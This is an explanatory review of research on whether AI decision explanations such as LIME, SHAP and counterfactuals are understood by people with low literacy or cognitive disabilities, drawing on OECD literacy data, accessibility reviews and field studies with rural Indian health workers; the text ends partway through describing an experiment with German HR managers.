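# Do explanations of AI systems work for people with low literacy or cognitive disabilities?

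## What are AI explanations supposed to do, and for whom?

An AI explanation is information about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how the system generally behaves. Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a payment, and explanations are one of the main protections that lawmakers and designers offer the people affected. Suppose a woman who reads with difficulty gets a letter from the benefits office. An automated system has checked her income and cut her monthly payment, and the letter gives the reasons on its second page. If the office has her income wrong, she could find the mistake there.

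Under a recital of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* page, an explanation should give affected persons a basis for exercising their rights. An affected person is anyone who is the subject of an AI system's decision or who acts on its output, whether or not they operate the system. This protection rests on the assumption that someone who learns why a decision went against them can do something about it. That is plausible for a confident reader with time and the relevant records, but there is little direct evidence on whether it holds for people with low literacy, older adults or people with cognitive disabilities.

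### One loan refusal, several explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a man a loan. The bank might tell him only that it used an automated system to assess him. This is disclosure, which means telling people that AI is in use, or what its limits or risks are, without necessarily giving any reason for the output. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cover both disclosure and explanation. Under the principles, as reprinted by LexBlog, those who build and run AI should tell people when they are dealing with it and, where feasible, give them plain information on the factors or logic behind a decision.

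If the bank does want to explain the refusal, it could use a feature attribution, which shows how much each part of the application moved the result towards approval or refusal. The man might see a bar chart showing that his income counted heavily against him, his debts counted against him less, and his ten years at one address counted in his favour. Two common methods produce such charts. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant and divides it among the features. Each feature's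 share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

If the average risk score is 20% and this applicant's is 70%, SHAP might explain the 50-point gap by assigning 35 points to income, 25 to debts and minus 10 to the stable address. A reader has to take in a fair amount from a chart like that. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that laypeople may be comfortable with a small number of weighted features, but they noted that interpretability depends on the audience, and the reader in their opening illustration is a doctor.

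A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the usual example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the explanation is that the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. Software typically finds such an explanation by searching for a small change to the application that reverses the decision, without anyone having to describe how the model works internally. Often more than one change would do this. The applicant might also have succeeded with fewer debts or a smaller loan, so someone has to choose which explanation to show.

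Counterfactual explanations are often considered easy to understand. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites psychological research in which children begin to reason about how the past might have gone differently at some point between the ages of five and twelve. That research is about child development and does not show how well an adult with an intellectual disability would understand a conditional sentence in a bank letter.

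An explanation by example would show the man past applicants who resemble him, such as three people with similar incomes and debts who later missed payments. He then has to work out which similarity mattered. Or the bank could give him a written or spoken rationale in ordinary sentences, such as that his income is too low for the amount he asked for. A staff member or a language model can write one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call the rationale a self-explanation when the model is justifying its own output. A rationale probably looks the friendliest of these formats, but fluent wording doesn't guarantee that it matches what the system computed.

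### From notice to remedy

Wachter and colleagues gave explanations three aims: to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change for a better result next time. Advice about what to change, which researchers call recourse, assumes the decision was correct, so it doesn't help someone who believes the decision was wrong. If the benefits office has credited the woman with somebody else's wages, she needs to contest the decision, not learn how to qualify next year. Huang and Grote observe that contesting leaves the affected person to find the error. Showing that a model is reliable overall is a job for its developers and the authority that uses it.

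For the explanation to protect her, six things must happen.

1. She receives it. The office may have sent it to an old address, or to an online account that she never opens.
2. She reads it or hears it. She may see two dense pages and put them in a drawer.
3. She understands it. She may get through every word and still take "assessed earnings" to mean her take-home pay.
4. She judges whether the output is wrong. She may grasp that the office counted £900 of wages without realising that £400 of it came from a job she had already left.
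5. She acts. An appeal usually means a form, a deadline and some nerve.
6. She obtains a correction. Someone at the office has to look again, change the decision and restore the money.

A failure at any step wastes the earlier ones. If four in five people got through each of the six steps, about 26% would end up with a correction. If the explanation were perfectly clear to every reader and the other five steps stayed the same, the figure would rise only to about 33%. These numbers are invented for illustration, but they are a reason to be wary of equating better understanding with protection.

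The fourth step is hard even for good readers because the usual explanations give them little to judge with. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, imagine an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a bigger loan would have raised her chances. She finds this absurd, and she may well be right. But she has shown only that the model makes errors somewhere among cases similar to hers, and its decision about her could still be correct. They reach much the same conclusion about counterfactuals.

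Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision by the decision maker's own standards: wrong information about the person, overlooked facts that would have changed the result, and conflicting predictions from other models with equally good support. For the woman with the letter, wrong information is surely the most usable of these, and to spot it she would need a list of the facts the office holds about her. None of the standard explanation formats is designed to provide that list. A counterfactual that mentions only her income will not show her that the office has recorded the wrong number of children, and Huang and Grote likewise call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data. Both papers argue from concepts and definitions, so their point applies to any reader, however skilled.

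The reader has no control over the last step. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on the regulation of public-sector AI, one participant predicted that institutions that handled explanations and challenges properly would be "submerged by requests". An institution worried about this has some reason to prefer explanations that few people act on.

### Who the readers are

The people who develop explanation methods have mostly not had users with low literacy or cognitive disabilities in mind. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticize an "expert-centric bias" in the field, but they sort users into domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, which leaves out people such as benefit claimants. Afroogh and colleagues find no agreement among researchers on whom explanations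 are for.

Many adults have low literacy, meaning difficulty in using written text for everyday purposes. The best figures come from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 26% of adults across the participating member countries scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. The 17% at Level 1 can find a piece of information on a single page of up to a few hundred words if the question points fairly directly to it. The 9% below Level 1 can read single sentences, and most of them can also read a short, simple paragraph.

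To catch the mistake in the benefit letter, the woman has to compare a figure in it with a payslip and notice that the two disagree. On the OECD's scale, contradictory texts from several sources first appear in the description of Level 3, and 57% of adults score below that level. The comparison is rough, because the survey did not test benefit letters and people know their own wages better than they know a test passage, but it suggests that the difficulty extends well beyond the lowest scorers.

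Low numeracy adds to the problem. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a later analysis of the same survey, reports that 31% of adults score at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. They typically struggle to find one explicitly stated fact in a short text, follow simple instructions and fill in basic forms. These tasks make up much of the work of reading a decision letter and appealing against the decision.

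People with limited literacy also read differently. ODPHP's *What We Know About Users with Limited Literacy Skills*, a guide from the US government's health promotion office, draws on eye-tracking and usability studies with this group, mainly on websites. Some readers skip whole sections or start in the middle of a paragraph. Others, especially when the stakes feel high, read every word because they cannot scan for meaning, and go back over words and buttons they have already passed. They tend to take the first answer they find without checking it, so a reader could easily stop at the first reason in a letter before reaching the paragraph about appeals. They often describe themselves as reading well or very well, so saying they understood an explanation is weak evidence that they did.

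Adults aged 55 to 65 scored lower on average than younger adults in every skill the OECD tested, but the survey stops at 65 and so leaves out most pensioners. The OECD chapter also does not break its results down by disability, so it gives no figure for people with a cognitive disability, which is a lasting limitation in functions such as memory, attention, language or reasoning. Cognitive disabilities include intellectual disability, which begins early in life and affects learning and reasoning broadly, and dementia, which usually begins late in life and erodes abilities the person already had. Neurodivergent people, among them many autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia, think, concentrate or read in ways designers tend not to expect. Many of them have no cognitive disability in this sense, and some read very well.

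These groups overlap, since a person can be 80, have dementia and have left school at 14. People within each group also vary a great deal. ODPHP reports that when the team behind one US health website watched five people look for information, each person went about it in a completely different way.

The evidence is against placing all these readers on a single scale from capable to vulnerable. The OECD's *Do countries face different low skill challenges* reports that 64% of the adults the survey counts as low-skilled are weak in both literacy and numeracy, 20% in literacy alone and 16% in numeracy alone. Low literacy also does not mean low intelligence. Some people could not take the test because of a language barrier, and the OECD estimates that almost all of them belong at the bottom of the test's scale. Nearly all of them were born abroad, and 31% had education beyond secondary school.

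AI literacy, or knowledge of what AI systems do, how they learn and how they fail, is separate from the ability to read. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) examined how human-resources managers, who presumably read well, interpreted a recruiting tool. Counterfactuals and statements of the model's criteria either made no difference to the managers' objective understanding or reduced it, particularly among those with low or medium AI literacy. Managers with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that explanations helped, but their measured understanding was lower. These results come from professionals and can't be assumed to hold for the groups above, but they do show that being able to read an explanation is not enough to understand it.

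### Plain language and easy read

Plain language is one of two writing formats that people usually propose for making explanations accessible. The International Plain Language Federation's *What is plain language?* defines a text as plain if its wording, structure and design let the intended readers find what they need, understand it and use it. The Federation and its founding bodies adopted that definition in 2014, and the International Organization for Standardization based its 2023 standard on it. About 7% of the standard's roughly 485 ideas concern word choice, and the rest cover matters such as order, headings and layout.

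Easy read is narrower and stricter. It is mainly for people with intellectual disabilities. The rules in Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2017) include short sentences with one idea in each, a new line for every sentence, large type, and pictures beside the text. Writers should involve people with intellectual disabilities in the work and have them check the result.

Inclusion Europe also warns that graphs and tables can be very hard to understand, and asks writers to replace percentages and big numbers with words like "few" and "many". A SHAP chart is a graph of numbers, and the standard loan counterfactual includes two five-digit sums. Removing those sums makes the counterfactual easier to read, and the refused applicant still learns that he earned too little. But he no longer learns what income the bank had on file for him, which he would need to know to notice a mistake.

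## Who has been studied, and how is understanding measured?

Researchers could test whether the shorter explanation is better for the refused applicant by giving both versions to people who read with difficulty and checking what they understand from each. An article on AIhub describes a review of more than 200 studies from 2012 to 2022 that tested AI explanations on people. But the reviews that looked for disabled participants found hardly any, and they contain little information about how well any of the participants could read.

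### What the reviews counted

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct count of who has been studied. The researchers searched for papers from 2019 to 2024 using terms for AI explanation, users and evaluation. They screened 523 results and found 79 papers that had tested explanations on end users. In 29 of these, the participants were specialists, such as radiologists or air traffic controllers. Another 33 used non-experts, including high school students and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), and 17 mixed technical and non-technical users. Peixoto and colleagues found one study that included people who reported a visual impairment, and none that included people with any other disability.

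That count depends on what the original researchers recorded. If they never asked about disability, their study appears to have had no disabled participants. Some of the larger samples probably did include a few people with dyslexia or a mild cognitive impairment, but the results don't show how those people did.

*The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) started from accessibility research instead, searching four leading journals and conferences on accessibility and human-computer interaction. It filtered papers first by words for disability or accessibility, then by words for AI, and then by words for explainability. The count fell from 2,936 papers to 1,092, then 147, and finally 10 that Choudhury verified by hand as relevant to explainable AI.

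The fall from 2,936 to 10 is a little misleading because only five of the ten papers came through the filters. The other five came from other venues, and Choudhury either knew them already or found them in preliminary searches. The counts for the four venues also add up to 2,863, not 2,936. The search left out words such as "trust" and "uncertainty" because they returned too many papers to check, so it may have missed some relevant work, but these problems don't change the overall finding much.

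A bigger limit is that Choudhury's subject is sensory disability. Someone who can't see a photograph can't use a heat map showing which parts of it an AI system relied on, but might follow a spoken explanation. Someone with an intellectual disability might see the heat map clearly and not know what it means. Choudhury's result shows that accessibility researchers have paid little attention to AI explanations, but it doesn't show how much research there is on cognitive disability.

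The same goes for *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), which Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues limited to sight loss. They searched eight databases for 2019 to 2024, found 727 papers after removing duplicates, and kept four. Three of the four name older people among their intended audiences, and one names people with cognitive disabilities. But three of the papers discuss needs and opportunities, and only the fourth describes a working system. Nwokoye and colleagues could not tell how the explanations fitted into that system or how users had tested it. Peixoto and Pandey worked on two of these three reviews, and Choudhury discusses some of the same papers, so the reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

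None of the three searches included a word for literacy. For *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022) did search for "low-literate". It was one of 24 terms for places and populations, each of which they paired with eight phrases for explainable AI. They ran the resulting 192 searches on Google Scholar, a computing library and a preprint server between August and October 2021. Removing duplicates and passing mentions reduced the 208 papers they found to 115, of which 16 were about explainable AI in the Global South. They estimated that researchers had published about 18,000 papers on explainable AI over the same three years.

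Only three of the 16 papers involved the system's intended users, and only one team had deployed its system with them. One team consulted clothing designers and buyers at an Indian fashion house, and another interviewed community health workers in rural India. The review covers only English-language papers up to 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Living in the Global South is also a very rough stand-in for low literacy, as the fashion buyers show. A later study gives little reason to think practice was changing quickly. For *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people building AI for social projects. Most knew of explainable AI, but many did not incorporate it.

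### Why crowdworkers are a poor stand-in

Researchers who want to study "ordinary users" often recruit crowdworkers. For *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They wanted people without technical expertise, and the sample suited that purpose, since 79% of participants reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. However, 64% had at least a bachelor's degree, four people (2%) had not finished high school, and 8.5% were 65 or older. There is no reason to think that many participants had low general literacy, even though most had low AI literacy.

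Quality controls probably narrow such samples further. Xuan and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks, and they excluded anyone who failed two of three attention checks. One check asked which of four pieces of information a user had given the model, and the correct answer was on the same page. A weak reader could fail this check despite concentrating hard, and so risk being excluded as inattentive. The checks removed only one person in this study, which suggests that few people with serious reading difficulties had signed up.

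Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, tested how well two groups understood German texts. One group was 18 people with intellectual disabilities from an Austrian educational programme, many of whom had autism, Down syndrome or developmental delay. The other was 18 people without cognitive impairments, mostly current or former students. Everyone read twelve texts on a tablet and answered four multiple-choice questions about each. Some texts were originals, and others had been simplified by professionals or by software. The participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the comparison group answered 92.8% correctly.

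On 25 of the 48 questions, all 18 people in the comparison group answered correctly. A researcher who had tested only them would have concluded that the texts caused little difficulty, and would have had trouble telling a good version from a bad one. The comparison group found the software's output at least as hard as the original texts on every measure, while participants with intellectual disabilities rated it slightly easier. The comparison group came from university mailing lists, not a crowdwork site, and the texts were not about AI. Even so, it would be rash to assume that the explanation that works best for 200 graduates on Prolific will also work best for people with an intellectual disability, let alone work as well for them.

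### Six ways to measure understanding

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The main options are below, applied to the case of the woman whose benefits office counted wages from a job she had left.

| Measure | What a researcher might ask her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | How satisfied are you with this letter? | A friendly letter can please someone who has misread it. |
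| Felt understanding | How well did you understand it? | People who misread a letter often don't know it. |
| Quiz questions | How much in wages did the office count? | She can guess, or match words without grasping them. |
| Predicting the next output | If your wages fell by £100, would your payment change? | Imagined cases are hard, and common sense may supply the answer. |
| Saying it back | Can you tell me in your own words why your payment fell? | She may understand more than she can put into words. |
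| Decision | Would you appeal, and on what grounds? | She may choose correctly out of habit or on someone's advice. |

Ratings of satisfaction and felt understanding are easy to collect. Peixoto and colleagues report that many of the studies they reviewed used rating scales for perceived understandability, trust and satisfaction, while others gave people a task and recorded how accurately and quickly they made decisions. Ratings are not evidence of tested understanding, meaning what a person can correctly say, predict or do after an explanation. They are still useful for some purposes, since people are unlikely to keep reading a letter they find unbearable.

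People's sense of how well they understand a system can be higher or lower than their tested understanding, so researchers can't correct self-ratings by simply lowering them all. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, the human-resources managers with high AI literacy felt helped by explanations, but their measured understanding fell. Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a university admissions system in which showing people the model's inner workings improved their tested understanding but not their felt understanding, possibly because there was so much to take in.

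Quizzes, predictions and retelling test understanding, the third of the six steps from notice to remedy. A decision task can also test the fourth step, judging whether the output is wrong, but only if the researcher mixes correct and incorrect outputs. If every output is incorrect, a person who appeals against everything gets a perfect score without reading the explanation. None of these measures covers the later steps of filing an appeal and getting the money back. The minimum score an explanation should reach before an organisation may rely on it is a separate question about accountability.

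### Confident misreadings

Most quizzes test whether people have picked up what an explanation contains. Xuan and colleagues also tested whether people noticed what it left out. Their 200 participants imagined a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease. Half saw explanations of a decision tree and half saw explanations of a logistic regression, both simple types of model.

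Each participant saw four explanations in random order, each for a different disease and a different patient:

- a bar chart of feature importance, showing how much each measurement matters to the model overall;
- a map of how the prediction for one patient changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed;
- a counterfactual explanation in words;
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table.

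After each explanation, participants marked two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first statement, so the correct answer for the second was always "cannot infer". Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and then rated how easy the explanation was to understand.

On the first kind of statement, 85% were right about the map, 68% about the bar chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. With three answers to choose from, guessing would give about 33%. On the second kind, 39% were right about the counterfactual and significantly fewer about each of the others. People who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second. They also rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand than the other two, although they most often inferred things from these two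 that the explanations didn't show.

Average confidence barely reflected this, at 72 for statements that the explanation settled and 67 for those it did not. When the explanation settled a statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly, but when it did not, those who misread the explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. This reversal was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself but not for the map or the counterfactual, so the result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

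The "cannot infer" statements were also a demanding test. One was that, according to the model, raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart shows how much each measurement matters but not in which direction, so it doesn't settle whether the statement is true. But many people already believe that a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and some may have answered from that belief. This is a fair objection to the score, but a weaker one to the worry that people read too much into explanations, because people fill gaps in the same way outside experiments. A claimant who learns that income matters most to a benefits model could easily conclude that her income caused the cut to her payment, even though the chart describes the model in general and contains nothing about her case.

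These well-educated participants were also wrong about counterfactuals almost half the time, even on the statement that the explanation gave them enough information to judge. This counts against the common view that counterfactuals are easy to understand. People with low literacy might do worse, or they might be more cautious and less overconfident, but the study included too few people with little schooling to tell.

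### Testing people with intellectual disability

Using this design with people with intellectual disabilities would create other problems. *Why ask them?*, Kooijmans's (2025) doctoral thesis on questionnaires for this group, describes several ways their answers can be unreliable. Some people tend to agree with whatever the questioner says, especially when they don't know the answer. Others change an answer when someone hints at a different one, or pick the last option they heard because they cannot remember the whole list. In the study by Säuberli and colleagues, the typical participant with an intellectual disability could repeat four or five digits in order from memory, compared with seven in the comparison group.

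If someone tends to say yes whatever the question, their answer to "Did you understand the explanation?" is almost useless as a measure of understanding. In a true-or-false quiz, someone who agrees with everything scores 100% if every statement is true and 50% if half of them are. Researchers disagree about how common this habit is. Kooijmans reviewed 49 studies on adapting questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities and found mixed results on whether they agree more often than others do. More of them understand yes-or-no questions than any other format, so switching to another format would mean fewer people understand the questions.

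The review recommends adding a "don't know" option so that people who are lost don't choose at random. This fits poorly with Xuan and colleagues' method, in which a participant who doesn't understand the question may well choose "cannot infer" and get the same mark as one who understood exactly what the explanation left out.

Rating scales also have limits. Kooijmans recommends at most three options for people with mild to moderate intellectual disability, and at most five for people with milder difficulties. Xuan and colleagues used a seven-option scale for ease of understanding and a confidence scale that went up to 100. Säuberli and colleagues used five options, with words, colours and faces to help, but ratings were still the least reliable of their measures for participants with intellectual disabilities. Quiz answers best distinguished the original texts from the professional simplifications.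 This comparison reasonably assumes that the professional versions were easier, but the study did not establish that separately.

Reading speed did not distinguish the versions well, but unlike the scores, it showed that some participants with intellectual disabilities had skimmed or skipped the text. Their recorded speeds were thousands of words per minute. They may have done this because the text reappeared on screen with the questions. Still, a wrong answer from someone who skipped the text shows a failure to read it, the second of the six steps, and needs a different remedy from a wrong answer by someone who read every line.

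Many people in this group need help to complete a questionnaire, and the helper can influence their answers. Kooijmans, Langdon and Moonen (2022), in *Assisting children and youth with completing self-report instruments introduces bias*, tested this with 120 people aged 11 to 23 in Dutch residential care, most of whom had a mild intellectual disability or scored just above that range. They randomly assigned participants to complete a survey about their care either alone, with their own care worker, or with a researcher they had never met. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.49 for those who answered alone, 2.45 with the researcher and 2.88 with the care worker. The survey already used simple language, pictures and a read-aloud function.

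In later discussions, young people from the same organisation talked about not wanting to anger or hurt a care worker, and about depending on care workers for things like contact with their families. Some also suspected that others might give low scores on purpose when nobody was watching, so it is unclear which score was most accurate. The care workers were helping people rate the workers' own service, and the effect would probably be smaller if they were helping people rate a letter from a bank. In a quiz, the risk is instead that a helper who knows the answer gives it away, for example by nodding.

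Many people will read a real decision letter with a supporter beside them, so banning helpers from tests would not solve the problem. Researchers would ideally test people both alone and with help, and report the two scores separately. A supporter's answers can't replace the person's own. In one study that Kooijmans cites, almost 68% of adults with intellectual disabilities reported having mental health problems, while people close to them reported such problems in 24% of the adults.

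This advice on questionnaires mostly concerns people with mild or moderate intellectual disability, because few of the 49 studies included anyone with a more severe disability. It does not cover dementia. For someone with dementia, a quiz taken ten minutes after the explanation could test their memory rather than their understanding. Säuberli and colleagues left the text on screen during the questions, which would help with this and is closer to real life, where people can usually keep the letter.

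## Do people with low literacy or little schooling understand AI explanations?

On the little evidence that exists, people with low literacy or little schooling mostly do not understand AI explanations. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues showed AI explanations to 35 community health workers in rural India, all of whom struggled to understand them (*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, 2024). Most of these women had not gone beyond high school, but they could read, and the researchers did not test how well. The study is therefore weaker evidence about adults who score below Level 1 on the OECD's literacy scale.

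### A mock diagnosis of a doll

Community health workers in India are local women who receive a few weeks of medical training and then visit families at home to help with pregnancy, vaccination and newborn care. The 35 in this study worked in western Uttar Pradesh and had done the job for 14 years on average. Thirteen had completed middle school, 15 high school, and seven had a degree. Most used a smartphone, none used a computer, and most had never heard of AI.

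The researchers built a mock phone app that appeared to diagnose jaundice, a yellowing of the skin caused by a build-up of bilirubin in the blood. In newborns, the yellowing spreads from the head down to the feet as jaundice gets worse, so yellow palms and soles suggest a severe case. Each worker photographed a life-size baby doll coloured yellow, and the app reported how severe the jaundice was. The app contained no AI, and the researchers chose the result before each interview.

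The worker then looked at two pictures meant to explain the result, one after the other, and said aloud what she thought each one meant. The first, a simplified LIME explanation, showed the original photo beside a copy with yellow over the parts of the body that had counted towards the result and grey over the rest. The second, a simplified SHAP explanation, showed the original photo and three copies, each labelled with a possible answer (mild, moderate or severe). Yellow squares on each copy marked the parts that counted towards that answer, and green squares marked the parts that counted against it. The copies were ordered from the answer the app was most confident in to the least.

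Okolo and colleagues chose pictures because earlier research had found that graphical interfaces suit people with low literacy. They also made the pictures easier to understand than the standard versions. They translated the text into Hindi, and they changed the colours because staff at a local organisation warned that health workers would take the standard red to mean danger. They kept changing the pictures between interviews as they heard what confused people.

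### What the workers saw in the pictures

The most common mistake was to read the highlighted areas as symptoms. Workers thought the yellow patches showed where the baby had jaundice, but they were supposed to show which areas had led the app to its answer. One worker took the yellow squares for infected parts and the green squares for healthy ones. All the workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body, and said so when the researchers asked about the disease by itself. But when the conversation returned to the picture, they again said that some parts had more jaundice than others.

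This difference matters when the app is wrong, though it may look small because yellow skin is both a symptom of jaundice and a good reason to diagnose it. Suppose a real app mistook yellow lamplight on a baby's feet for jaundice and highlighted the feet. A worker who understood the highlighting could look at the feet, see that they were a normal colour, and reject the result. A worker who took the highlighting for a finding would conclude that the feet were diseased, and so have a second reason to believe the app's mistake.

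The workers also looked for a story in the rows of photos. Some thought the SHAP picture showed one baby getting steadily sicker. Another, whose copies were in the order moderate, mild, severe, decided that the baby had fallen ill, improved with medicine and then relapsed. Others saw several different babies. Writing "The image you entered" in Hindi above the original photo did not help most of them. These were sensible readings, since a health leaflet might well use a row of pictures to show how a disease develops. Nothing in the workers' experience would have suggested that the photos were ordered by a computer's confidence in three possible answers.

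A third misunderstanding was that workers often took the app's result as a definite fact. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". They compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, devices they use every day without needing to know how they work. When a picture conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they began to doubt their own knowledge instead of the app. The closest Hindi word for "predicted" also means "prophesied", however, and one worker gathered from it that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one.

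Smaller details went wrong too, including several that the researchers had added to make the pictures clearer.

| Detail in the picture | Intended meaning | What one or more workers took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grey over the baby's face | The face counted less towards the result | The baby has darker skin |
| Colour bar, mostly yellow | A key running from low to high importance | Three-quarters of the baby has jaundice |
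| Copies of different sizes | Larger means the app is more confident | Children of different ages |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the app is | A body temperature of 95°F |
| −0.000010 | A tiny contribution against the result | 10 |
| A bigger circle around the stomach | The stomach is a bigger area | The stomach mattered most |

Only one of the 35 workers could use the colour bar to make sense of a picture. The workers almost always read the diagnosis at the top of the screen, but tended to ignore the rest of the text and go straight to the images. They tried to interpret everything in the images. One worker took an outline slightly darker than the patch inside it as a sign that the jaundice was spreading outwards.

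The plainest version was the most successful. It had a single image without colours, circles around the important areas, and a written label explaining that these parts of the body had contributed more to the prediction. After reading the label, one worker said, almost correctly, that the stomach, feet, chest and shoulders were playing a larger role in telling the computer that the baby had jaundice. Two others also moved closer to the correct meaning.

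The paper is inconsistent about how much removing the colour helped. Its discussion describes the improvement as drastic, but according to its findings, only a few workers benefited and most still saw the circled areas as symptoms. The findings are more reliable because they describe what particular workers said.

### Why they still wanted explanations

The workers still strongly favoured having explanations in the app. They had only a few weeks of formal training, and many hoped to learn from the explanations. They also expected families to trust them more, because the explanations would show that the app had not reached its diagnosis at random. Two said patients already trusted them more when they brought paper picture aids. Some worried about giving families too much detail, and one thought it would make villagers panic.

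One worker, whose support was conditional, found both pictures very confusing and told the researchers to remove them unless people could understand them. Her view is more useful to a designer than a yes or no because it distinguishes between wanting an explanation and wanting these pictures. The workers also wanted a different kind of explanation, one that told them which symptoms had affected the app's assessment so that they could tell parents.

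Most of the workers already trusted the app before they saw the pictures, and Okolo and colleagues report that the pictures strengthened this trust. So people who could not say what an explanation meant still found it reassuring. This evidence comes from interviews with the workers. Nobody tested whether they would have followed a wrong diagnosis, and the app's answer always looked reasonable because the doll was yellow.

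### How far the jaundice study reaches

The design may have caused some of the confusion. The researchers used yellow, the colour of jaundice, to mark important areas on a picture of a yellow baby, so the marks were easy to mistake for a symptom. But colour can't be the whole cause. When the researchers switched to pink, workers thought dark pink meant more severe jaundice, and most still saw symptoms when there was no colour at all. Okolo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the confusion came from their drawings, the complexity of diagnosing jaundice, or LIME and SHAP themselves.

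The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the workers struggled because they had little schooling. The seven with degrees struggled as well. Other research suggests that professionals might also have had trouble with at least part of the task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), professional nurses and shift planners looked at staffing forecasts in which a shaded band showed the range of likely values, so a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast. The nurses read the forecasts well, but when asked which days were most uncertain, they tended to pick the days when the band was highest instead of widest. A short explanation of how to read the band did not solve the problem.

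Uncertainty therefore seems hard to show clearly in pictures to almost anyone. The health workers had further difficulties, since many were unsure whether they were looking at one baby or several. Measuring how much more they struggled would require a study that showed both groups the same pictures.

The women in the jaundice study were workers, not patients. They knew far more about jaundice than most parents do and used that knowledge to guess what the pictures meant, so a parent might well understand less. But a person reading about a decision on her own benefits knows her wages better than any official does, and the study's participants had no similar advantage. A staff member from the local organisation sat in on the interviews to put the women at ease. Her presence may have made them more polite about the app, but they still said they were confused.

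### What the workers thought AI was

Earlier interviews with the same kind of workers in the same region help explain many of the misreadings. In 2020, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues sent 21 of these workers a two-and-a-half-minute video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia, then interviewed them by telephone (*It cannot do all of my work*, 2021). The researchers made two versions because they worried that a story flattering to the app would produce only praise. Eight workers saw a mother who is enthusiastic about the app, and 13 saw one who is suspicious of it.

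The workers knew very little about AI. They often assumed that it worked like human intelligence, and some expected it to diagnose every disease accurately. Many assumed that the machine knew more than they did. The video included a disclosure that the app sometimes makes mistakes, but they still found the app trustworthy. They may have thought that an app can be trusted if it is right most of the time.

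They were also confident that they would notice the app's mistakes. They usually planned to repeat the scan until the app gave the diagnosis they believed was correct. Repeating a measurement can help when a thermometer has slipped, but an AI model may repeat the same error every time, or may eventually produce the answer the worker wanted, whether or not she was right. The workers in the jaundice study, by contrast, tended to give way when the app's picture contradicted their judgment. People may overestimate how willing they would be to overrule an app, although the two studies involved different women and different apps.

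An explanation of one diagnosis can't easily correct ideas like these, because it is written for readers who already know what a model is and that it can be wrong. In *Explorable Explainable AI*, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2024) tried to teach some of this through the explanation itself. They gave health workers in rural India a mock tool that predicted child malnutrition, with explanations that the workers could explore instead of only looking at a fixed picture. In interviews afterwards, the workers showed a more nuanced understanding of AI. This result is more encouraging than that of the jaundice study, but the researchers didn't give other workers a fixed picture with the same information, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from exploring.

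### Schooling and AI literacy

The health workers had little schooling and knew little about AI, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more. *Explained, yet misunderstood*, the experiment with human-resources managers, helps a little because its participants presumably read well and differed mainly in how much they thought they knew about AI.

The 410 managers, all based in Germany, first saw a recruiting dashboard that ranked job applicants without explaining the ranking. The researchers had copied it from a real product. The ranking needed explaining because the top applicant had a much lower skill match than some of those below. Each manager then saw the dashboard again with one of three additions, chosen at random: a list of the important features, a "what if?" panel with counterfactuals, or the general criteria behind the ranking. After seeing each version, they rated how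 trustworthy, clear and useful it was. They also marked five statements about it "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", including one that the second-placed applicant had more suitable skills.

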